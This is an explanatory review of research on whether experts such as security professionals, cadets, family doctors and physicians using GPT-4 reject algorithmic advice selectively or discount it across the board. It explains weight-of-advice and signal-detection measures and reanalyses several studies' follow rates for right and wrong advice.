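# Expert resistance to algorithmic advice: selective or indiscriminate?

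## How to tell selective resistance from blanket discounting

Algorithmic advice is a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation that a computer system produces for a person who makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read a chest X-ray alongside a program's estimate of whether the patient has pneumonia, or a child-welfare screener may see a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. The program may be a short statistical formula or a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Researchers have long known that people misuse such advice both by giving it more weight than it deserves (automation bias) and by giving it too little weight relative to their own information (automation neglect).

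Experts have a reputation for neglecting algorithmic advice. In one set of experiments, national security professionals moved less toward an algorithm's estimate than lay people did. In a trial of the language model GPT-4, physicians with access to the model diagnosed no better than physicians without it, although the model alone scored higher than both groups. Experts may overrule an algorithm because they are stubborn or because they have caught a mistake, and catching mistakes is a large part of why the decision is left to them.

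Which advice experts resist matters more than how much they resist. Selective resistance means rejecting wrong advice clearly more often than right advice. Blanket discounting means giving advice too little weight whether it is right or wrong. Its opposite, blanket acceptance, means following advice at a high rate whether it is right or wrong. Selective resistance and blanket discounting need quite different remedies. Pressing selective experts to comply would remove a working safeguard. Blanket discounters also stop some errors, but only by chance, and they reject right answers at the same rate.

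### Why low trust leaves the question open

Asking experts how much they trust an algorithm may not show whether they reject its advice selectively. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that his proposal is the best available, or trust an adviser in general and reject a particular tip.

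Questionnaire answers track behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether resistance is selective, because it would concern how often people follow advice, not which advice they follow. Two doctors may each reject half of a program's recommendations, one rejecting mostly the bad ones and the other rejecting at random. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI in the right cases. However, 20 of those studies used novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers, which limits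 what the review can show about experts.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists who study advice have a standard method for observing reliance directly. The person making the decision, called the judge, considers the case alone and commits to a first estimate. The judge then sees advice from a source called the advisor and gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first. By comparing the advice with the two estimates, the researcher can see how it affected the judge's judgement.

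When the answers are numbers, the usual summary is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a ceasefire at 40%, the model's figure is 80%, and she revises hers to 52%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the model's, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate. It is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it.

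This formula doesn't include the true value, so the forecaster's 0.3 would be the same whether the model was accurate or badly off. Averaging over people and cases also hides how they used the advice. A mean of 0.3 can come from people who move three tenths of the way toward the advice every time, or from people who adopt it fully in three cases out of ten and ignore it in the other seven. The second group might choose those three cases very well or on a whim. Weight of advice can help distinguish selective resistance from blanket discounting only if the researcher calculates it separately for good and bad advice, for instance for cases where the advice was closer to the truth than the first estimate and cases where it was further away.

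Without the first estimate, researchers can't tell whether a doctor who ends up agreeing with the program followed its advice or reached the same diagnosis by herself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the first estimate differed from the advice. Most recent work does collect a first estimate. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the studies they reviewed used a sequence of this kind, at least in part.

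### Two follow rates

A follow rate is the share of cases in which a person adopts the advice. For yes-or-no decisions, the researcher needs two follow rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice.

If an expert and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI is right in 70 of them, the expert's first answer is right in the other 30. Her final accuracy on these cases depends entirely on which answers she switches.

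| Who decides | Switches where the AI is right (70 cases) | Switches where the AI is wrong (30 cases) | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective expert | 60 | 6 | 84 |
| Blanket discounter (switches in 30% of each) | 21 | 9 | 42 |
| Blanket accepter (switches in 90% of each) | 63 | 27 | 66 |
| Expert alone | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| AI alone | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The selective expert gains 60 correct answers from the AI and loses 6 of her own. The blanket discounter leaves 49 correct recommendations unused but still does better than she would have alone, so a study that compared her only with unaided colleagues would find that the AI had helped.

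Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a share f of the cases, regardless of the quality of the advice, can expect 30 + 40f correct answers. That is 30 if she never switches and 70, the AI's own score, if she always does. Trusting the AI more across the board can therefore raise her expected score to 70 at most. To reach 84, she needs some knowledge of where the AI goes wrong.

The example also shows that experts with the same low average reliance on the AI can get very different results. The blanket discounter switches in 30 cases out of 100. Another expert might also switch in 30 cases, all of them cases where the AI is right, and finish with 60 correct. An unlucky third expert might switch in exactly the 30 cases where the AI is wrong and finish with none correct.

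### Discrimination and threshold

A follow rate can change with discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, or with the threshold, a person's general readiness to accept advice. The threshold can change while discrimination stays the same. Signal detection theory, a framework for describing how well an observer distinguishes signal from noise, provides a way to measure the two separately.

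We can model an expert as judging how plausible each recommendation is and accepting those above a cut-off, called the threshold. Right recommendations tend to seem more plausible than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two groups, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. If the expert lowers her threshold, she accepts more right advice and more wrong advice.

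Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this model to people who first disagree with an AI. Write H for the follow rate on right advice and F for the follow rate on wrong advice. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell right from wrong advice. A positive c means a reluctant advice-taker and a negative c a ready one. In the 100-case example the selective expert has a d′ of about 1.9 and a c close to zero. The blanket discounter and the blanket accepter both have a d′ of exactly zero, with thresholds of about 0.5 and −1.3. They differ a great deal in attitude and not at all in skill.

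The gap between the two follow rates is easier to read than d′ and usually good enough, but it shrinks when someone accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. With a d′ of 1, a person with a neutral threshold follows 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, a gap of 38 points. A very reluctant person with the same d′ might follow 16% and 2%, a gap of 14 points, even though she tells right advice from wrong equally well.

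A high threshold is not necessarily a fault. If the AI had been right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, the blanket discounter would have ended with 58 correct answers and the blanket accepter with 34. Berger and colleagues derive the general result that leaning toward the advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

They then estimated both quantities from ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists or endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera), while others were lay people judging news headlines, deepfake videos or hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% of cases where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people showed some ability to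 tell right advice from wrong, but also a strong reluctance to follow either. Berger and colleagues blame both the limited discrimination and the reluctance for the disappointing results of AI advice. They also found no systematic differences on these measures between people who were more and less accurate without help, so skill at a task may not bring skill at judging advice about it.

The 34% and 80% figures are less reliable than they look, because in four of the ten datasets nobody gave a first answer before seeing the advice. For those datasets, the researchers inferred switching by comparing people who had advice with a separate group who had none. Where the group with advice moved away from the AI, the researchers set the follow rate to zero.

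### Measures of appropriate reliance

In research on human-AI decisions, Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures for cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of times she switches to the advice when her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. It equals the follow rate for right advice. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of times she keeps her first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. It equals one minus the follow rate for wrong advice. Someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 1 on both.

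Each number means little without the other, as the experiment in the same paper illustrates. About 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and could revise each answer after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the group that saw only the AI's verdicts, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, and the low AI reliance as a sign that they under-used correct advice.

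The first half of that reading is hard to accept. People rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time, so they followed it 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they followed right advice (29.6%). Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the gap of one and a half points is what blanket discounting would produce. This is not surprising, since these participants got only 55.5% of the reviews right on their own and had little basis for judging the advice. In the other group, where the display highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, people followed right advice about 39% of the time and wrong advice about 31%. They seem to have been modestly better at telling right advice from wrong, although the rise in following right advice was only just statistically significant.

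Explanations can also lead people to accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance (they accepted more right advice) than those who saw feature-based explanations, and lower relative self-reliance (they accepted more wrong advice) than those who saw no explanation. One would expect this pattern if example-based explanations lowered the threshold for accepting advice.

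### An interface that moved the threshold

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on such a shift. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 240 people living in Germany or Austria who had some experience buying or evaluating used cars. They excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so this is evidence about lay people. Each participant saw 16 real listings, with photographs and technical details, and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three independent automotive experts had determined the correct answers. The language model GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose listings so that it was right for exactly 75% of the pool.

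One group of 60 saw only the AI's overall verdict. The group shown the most detail, also 60 people, saw that verdict plus separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, each with a written explanation. The added detail was meant to help people notice when the AI's answer was shaky by showing them how the AI had reached it.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts with explanations |
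|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The bottom row shows that accuracy rose with the richer interface, but following rose by nearly ten points for right advice and by more than eight for wrong advice. In signal detection terms, the threshold dropped by about 0.25, while d′ rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to about 0.38. Accuracy went up because the AI was right three times out of four, so more following of any kind produced more correct answers. A participant who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars could expect to get 75% right, which is better than either group's average.

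The people in this experiment were somewhat selective. Across all four versions of the interface, about 68% of their overrides rejected correct advice, compared with the 75% expected from overriding at random. The extra information barely improved their selectivity.

Agreement between the photograph-based and specification-based verdicts did sway participants. When they could see that the two matched, they followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Seeing the verdicts conflict, which might have served as a warning, changed almost nothing. The researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted.

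Participants did not answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the figures are rates of agreement and include cases in which people would have reached the AI's answer anyway. The four versions differed significantly in how people handled right advice, but not in how they handled wrong advice (p = 0.218), because each person saw only a few errors. The evidence that people got no better at telling right advice from wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much worse they became at catching errors.

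Participants who rated their own knowledge of cars more highly overrode the AI more often when it was wrong. This could mean that they were better at recognizing wrong advice, or that they were more willing to disagree with the AI in general. Only a comparison with how often they overrode it when it was right could distinguish these explanations.

### What a study has to record

To tell selective resistance from blanket discounting, researchers must give experts both right and wrong advice and count how often the experts follow each.

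Telling the two apart requires knowing how often experts follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, but many designs measure only one. If all the advice in a study was right, an expert who followed 40% of it might have followed 5% of wrong advice, or 40% of that too. If researchers looked only at wrong advice, a high follow rate shows that people accepted bad advice, but not whether they would have accepted good advice more readily. With records from working offices, nobody may ever learn whether the advice an official rejected was right.

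When these rates are missing, overall accuracy can sometimes show that an expert is selective, but it can't show that they aren't. An expert who treats all advice alike will score somewhere between their own unaided accuracy and the AI's, so if the expert and AI together reliably beat both, the expert must be telling good advice from bad to some extent. An expert who scores in between may still be highly selective. The expert who switched in 30 well-chosen cases never accepted a wrong recommendation, but still got only 60 answers right to the AI's 70.

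## National security professionals who gave advice less weight than lay people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay people the same advice on four questions. The professionals moved their forecasts toward the advice less than the lay people did, and Logg and colleagues concluded that this made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that experts resist algorithmic advice. For example, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite it as evidence that experts under-use superior AI recommendations.

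The professionals also heavily discounted advice from other people, so the result suggests a general preference for their own judgement more than distrust of machines. One of the four pieces of advice was badly wrong, but a single case is not enough to show whether the professionals could tell bad advice from good.

### Why people expected experts to reject algorithms

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the evidence in her head, and in statistical prediction a formula combines it. Meehl argued that formulas were more accurate. Robyn Dawes and others later showed that even very simple formulas could beat individual experts. In 2000 a meta-analysis extended the finding to general medicine, education and business forecasting.

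Meehl also reported that experts who heard about these results tended not to believe them. Logg and colleagues note that no one tested this resistance experimentally for decades, and that the evidence until then was mostly researchers' anecdotes. The debate over clinical versus statistical prediction also leaves open whether the resistance was selective, because a formula can be more accurate on average and still be wrong in the cases where experts override it.

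Two later findings shaped what researchers expected of experts. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen reported in 1986 that people who knew more about a subject made less use of a helpful rule. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. In one of their tasks, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

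Other researchers have since used the term for a dislike of algorithms in general, which goes beyond what the 2015 experiments showed. Logg and colleagues note that participants who had not seen the algorithm err either preferred it or were indifferent.

People also discount advice from other people. In typical experiments they move only 30–35% of the way toward another person's estimate. With a randomly chosen peer, they would usually do best to go halfway, because averaging two independent guesses cancels some of the error in each. Yaniv and Kleinberger, who documented this discounting in 2000, suggested that it happens because people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the advisor's. Overconfidence and anchoring on their first estimate may also contribute.

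People can adjust this discounting to the quality of the advice. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) describe one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, in which participants got feedback that let them learn how good their advisor was. The average weight of advice was 0.26 for participants with a poor advisor and 0.52 for those with a good one.

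Giving little weight to an algorithm's advice therefore shows distrust of algorithms only if the same kind of people give more weight to equally good human advice.

### Lay people gave algorithms more weight

In their experiments, Logg and colleagues averaged earlier participants' estimates, so they could truthfully describe the same number as either other people's estimate or an algorithm's output. They randomly assigned each lay participant to one of the two descriptions.

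| Task | Participants | Weight when attributed to an algorithm | Weight when attributed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' positions in the US chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers in their field tried to predict the romantic attraction result, they wrongly expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm less weight. Other researchers found a similar preference in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, where participants changed their answers after 31% of algorithmic advice and 18% of advice from other people.

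Lay people's preference for algorithms has limits. *Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017), an earlier version of the work, found that participants preferred a human expert to an algorithm whatever the subject. Lay people were also less keen on the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgement. When 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm over another participant, but 66% chose it over themselves.

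Lay people also underused the algorithm. Logg and colleagues told one group that the algorithm had averaged the estimates of 314 people, which should have led them to abandon their own guesses almost entirely, but they gave its advice a weight of 0.34. Lay people are a useful comparison group for the professionals, but their behavior doesn't show how much weight algorithmic advice deserves.

### The experiment with professionals

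A US government employee who worked in national security helped recruit the professionals by sending the survey to specialist email lists. Most who responded were government employees or contractors. The lay participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Logg and colleagues chose two geopolitical questions on which the professionals should feel more expert than lay people, and two questions on which neither group should. Three of the four questions were forecasts, and the fourth was about a photograph. The advice for the forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament with thousands of participants. Each person in the study saw the advice attributed either simply to an algorithm or to people, who were the tournament's forecasters for the forecasts and another person for the photograph.

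| Question | What happened | Advice | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the man in the photograph weigh? | 164 lb | 163 lb | Not applicable |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | No, it sold 76,230 | 20% | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | Yes, on 29 December | 12% | 1.55 |
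| Will the UK invoke Article 50, the formal step for leaving the EU, before 1 July 2017? | Yes, on 29 March | 54% | 0.42 |

The Brier score in the last column measures the error of a probability forecast. For a yes-or-no event, it is twice the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

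The professionals gave advice less weight than lay people did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Lay people again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both, and the difference between these patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The article shows the weights for each question only in charts, but Pálfi and colleagues put the professionals' weights between 15% and 30%, at or below the low end of the 30–35% range typical of advice-taking experiments.

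### Little weight for people or machines

If the professionals had distrusted algorithms in particular, they should have given more weight to the advice attributed to people. They don't seem to have done so, even though the human advice on the three forecasts was the average of a whole tournament's forecasters. They had also seen no record of the algorithm's mistakes, so this was not the reaction that Dietvorst and his co-authors had described. (Radiologists in *Do as AI say*, by contrast, rated advice lower when it carried an AI label.)

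Only 61 professionals answered all four questions, so an even split would have left about 30 in each group, too few to rule out a modest preference for either source. The evidence that professionals gave advice less weight overall is much stronger than the evidence that they treated the two sources identically.

Pálfi and colleagues note that the professionals also gave advice little weight on tasks unrelated to their expertise, such as the business forecast. An expert who resists advice because she knows something the advisor doesn't should be more open to it when guessing how much a stranger weighs. The professionals' resistance outside their field suggests a general habit of sticking with their first answer.

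Expertise may not explain why the professionals gave advice less weight. They were older on average than the lay group (46 against 39), and all but three of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the lay participants. The two groups also had different employers and were recruited differently. The professionals made forecasts at work only moderately often, with an average rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), against 2.3 for lay people. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two samples probably differ in many ways besides forecasting experience.

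### One badly wrong forecast

The advice on cyber sanctions put their chance at 12%, but the sanctions came two days before the deadline. Most people who moved toward that advice would have made their forecasts worse. Selective professionals would have given it little weight, and much more to the nearly perfect advice about the photograph and the good advice about Tesla.

Even a clear gap of that kind would be hard to interpret, because the bad advice was on a geopolitical question and the best advice was on questions outside the professionals' field. If the professionals gave less weight to the cyber forecast, they might have recognised that it was too low, or they might have been more attached to their own opinion on a subject they knew. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need good and bad advice both inside and outside the field, with several questions of each kind.

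The cyber advice was also not clearly a mistake that anyone could have caught. Events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight, so the forecast may have been reasonable when the tournament's forecasters made it. The effect of the advice also depended on the person's first answer. Someone who had put the chance of sanctions at 5% improved her forecast by moving toward 12%. On Article 50, the advice of 54% helped people who started lower and hurt people who started higher.

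Logg and colleagues compared the weights by group and by source, but did not report a comparison between good and bad advice. Their experiment therefore shows that the professionals discounted advice heavily, but not whether they discounted good and bad advice alike.

### How much accuracy the discounting cost

Lay people and the professionals were about equally accurate when the advice was attributed to people, but lay people were more accurate when it was attributed to an algorithm (p = 0.042 for the interaction between group and label). Logg and colleagues say the professionals did worse because they discounted the algorithm's advice.

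Discounting the advice would reduce accuracy on the photograph question. A person whose first guess was 190 lb would end about 21 lb too high after giving the advice a weight of 0.2, and about 12 lb too high after giving it a weight of 0.5. The published accuracy comparison excludes this question because it uses Brier scores, which apply only to probabilities.

On the three forecasts, the advice itself was poor overall. Its average Brier score was 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Taking more of this advice could therefore help or hurt, depending on where a person started:

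| First forecasts (Tesla, cyber, Article 50) | Ignores the advice | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 80%, 50%, 50% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

These are average Brier scores for two imaginary forecasters, so lower is better. The first does slightly worse the more advice she takes. The second, who starts out far too confident in Tesla, does better with the advice because it improves that forecast more than it worsens the one on cyber sanctions.

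Lay people may have been in the second position, which would explain why the extra weight they gave the algorithm was associated with better scores. The pooled scores don't show which position the professionals were in. The professionals may well have lost accuracy by discounting the advice, as Logg and colleagues say, but how much they lost depends on their first forecasts as well as on how heavily they discounted it.

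### A similar test with West Point cadets

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment with security professionals. The closest recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets are future officers, so this is evidence about training more than about long professional experience.

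Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, which produced the mix of good and bad advice that the earlier experiment lacked.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. Like the security professionals, they switched about as often after AI advice (6.5% of the time) as after human advice (6.1%). They paid more attention to how well tested the advisor was, switching in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

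Kahn and colleagues compared responses to wrong and right advice using only AI recommendations in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Each group failed to switch to right advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as averse to algorithms.

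The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The researchers describe these trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included trials in which it agreed. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. The public's total is similarly close to the number expected from all its AI trials. If the analysis does include trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

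The published numbers allow a rough correction for the cadets. If half of the AI advice was right, as random assignment should ensure, and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in their practice rounds, then right advice would have contradicted them in about 59 trials, and they would have followed it in about 29 (roughly 50%). Wrong advice would have contradicted them in about 199 trials, and they would have followed it in 20 (roughly 10%). These rates would make the cadets quite selective.

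These figures are uncertain. The count of 29 comes from subtraction and could easily be off by ten, and the cadets may have been less accurate under time pressure than in practice. The same method gives no clear answer for the public, because the direction of the result depends on how often their first answers were right. Still, the cadets' general reluctance to switch seems compatible with a fair ability to recognise wrong advice.

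### Family doctors who gave an algorithm equal weight

Not all experts discount advice heavily. *Adapting to the algorithm* cites Logg and colleagues, among others, for the claim that more knowledgeable experts typically reject both algorithmic and human recommendations. British family doctors behaved differently in the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues. The doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients and estimated each one's risk of colorectal cancer. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator that UK doctors can use in their practice software, and could revise their own.

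On average, the doctors gave equal weight to the algorithm and their own judgement, and the algorithm's influence did not fall substantially when it conflicted with their first estimate. This contradicts experienced doctors' claim in an earlier interview study that they ignored the algorithm when it disagreed with them.

Some of the difference may be because the doctors were judging an established tool on a task from their daily work, while the security professionals knew only that a number came from "an algorithm". The doctors had also volunteered from a list of people who had taken part in the group's earlier studies, so they may have been unusually open to research tools. The patients were hypothetical, so there were no real diagnoses to check QCancer's estimates against. The equal weighting therefore shows that experts can be receptive to an algorithm, but not that they would have resisted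 it when it was wrong.

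## Physicians given GPT-4 for diagnosis

The family doctors who tried QCancer all saw its estimate before giving their final answer. But physicians given a chatbot have to decide whether to ask it, how to describe the patient and how much of the reply to read, so they can miss good advice without rejecting it.

This possibility matters for the best-known trial of a language model in medicine, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it, but the trial was not designed to show whether they ignored good advice. In several later trials, physicians gained a good deal from language models.

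### The trial

Goh and colleagues recruited 50 US physicians in general specialties, 24 of them residents. They ran the trial in late 2023, when few doctors used chatbots regularly. In the group that got GPT-4, only 3 of the 25 physicians used a language model every week, and 9 had used one only once or never.

The researchers randomly chose half the physicians to have GPT-4 alongside their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the normal resources. Nobody was trained to write prompts, and most hospitals with chatbots offered no such training at the time.

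Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes (written patient cases), and the typical physician finished five. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers avoided cases with an obvious answer and replaced some giveaway terms with plain descriptions, such as a purple, red, lacy rash for "livedo reticularis".

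For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, who later reused the cases and the rubric, give the maximum as 19 points, which divide up like this:

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
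|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The physicians with GPT-4 were also slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

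The interval includes benefits large enough to be useful. The trial was designed to detect a gain of about 8 percentage points, so it could have missed a gain of 4 or 5. The results favoured GPT-4 more strongly on the final diagnosis, which counts for only 2 of the 19 points in the score. The odds of giving a final diagnosis that was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high for physicians who had GPT-4 (95% interval 0.9 to 4.0).

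### GPT-4 without a physician

To test GPT-4 alone, the researchers developed a prompt over several rounds, following published advice on prompt design. The prompt contained instructions but no worked examples. A physician on the team entered it with the full vignette and its questions, and did not alter the replies. The team ran the prompt three times in separate sessions and mixed the outputs with the physicians' answers for grading.

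GPT-4's median score was 92%. In the statistical model, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the control group, with a 95% interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide because three runs of six cases are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do on other cases, and the analysis treated the runs as repeated attempts by a single participant. Physicians had almost nothing to gain from GPT-4 if its true advantage was near 2 points, but they missed a large improvement if it was near 30, which would put GPT-4 close to a perfect score.

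GPT-4 also had an easier task than a doctor in a clinic, because clinicians had already questioned and examined each patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them up. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not support letting language models diagnose without a physician.

### Access to a chatbot is not the same as advice

The trial randomised access to a chatbot, not exposure to a stated recommendation. Goh and colleagues did not collect a first answer before physicians opened the chatbot, and they scored only physicians' final answers. The trial therefore doesn't show how often physicians followed GPT-4's advice when it was right or when it was wrong. The result would be a case of automation neglect if physicians had seen correct diagnoses from GPT-4 and given them too little weight, but this design can't establish that they did.

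The 92% comes from the research team's prompt, so it doesn't measure the quality of the advice that physicians received. A physician who typed a one-line question about a rash got a different reply, which might not have included a diagnosis.

Chat logs survive for 22 of the 25 physicians, and all 22 used the chatbot, so the result can't be explained by physicians never opening it. They may have asked too little or asked badly, not read the replies, or read them and disagreed. The rubric may also have given GPT-4 credit for thoroughness that physicians had no time to match.

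### What physicians typed in

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined the surviving logs and interviewed 22 physicians who had worked through practice cases with GPT-4. Physicians took four approaches: pasting in the whole case, pasting selected parts, summarising it in their own words, and typing short queries as they would into a search engine. The first and last were the most common. The logs from another trial, in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, show a similar mix, with many physicians pasting in a chest-pain case directly and others asking summarised or probing questions.

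Physicians occasionally skipped the chatbot. One or two did so on each of four of the six diagnostic cases, for a total of four to eight attempts. The 22 physicians completed 95 attempts that had both a log and a score.

Siden and colleagues expected physicians who pasted the whole case into GPT-4 to score higher than the others, but no way of using it was associated with higher scores. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 failed to improve scores because physicians gave it too little information.

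It does not entirely rule out the queries as an explanation. Physicians chose their own approach, and those who found a case hard may have been more likely to paste it in, which would hide a benefit of pasting. Siden and colleagues also could not reliably classify what physicians asked GPT-4 to do with the information. The research team's prompt asked for everything on the answer sheet, but a physician might have pasted in the same case and asked only for a list of diagnoses.

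### Replies that physicians skimmed or rejected

The logs record what GPT-4 wrote but not how much of it physicians read, so the evidence on whether they read the replies is only indirect. In the interviews, two physicians said that pasting a whole case into GPT-4 produced answers too wordy to be much help, and others said they asked it narrow questions to avoid reading irrelevant text. Physicians in the trial spent a median of under nine minutes on each case, including the time to write their own answer.

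Some of the physicians interviewed were reluctant to rely on GPT-4 for their reasoning. One wanted to check an idea against the data and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Another summarized the case because pasting it in felt like outsourcing the thinking. Physicians often used short queries when they already knew how they would answer and needed only a detail. These habits limit how often physicians can see output that conflicts with their own views, so they may reduce GPT-4's influence before there is any advice to reject.

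Later studies tested rejection more directly by showing physicians a diagnosis. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Those in the AI group first answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Participants were wrong at first when GPT-5 was right 178 times. They corrected 85 of these answers (48%) and left 93 wrong.

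That 48% is how often participants followed correct advice, which is far from always. The corresponding rate for incorrect advice is missing. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but the 69 appears to include all the answers that were initially correct, even those where GPT-5 agreed. The accuracy figures fit this reading, since they imply roughly 260 to 270 answers in the AI group, about a quarter of them initially correct. The 1 in 69 therefore understates how often participants followed incorrect advice when they received it.

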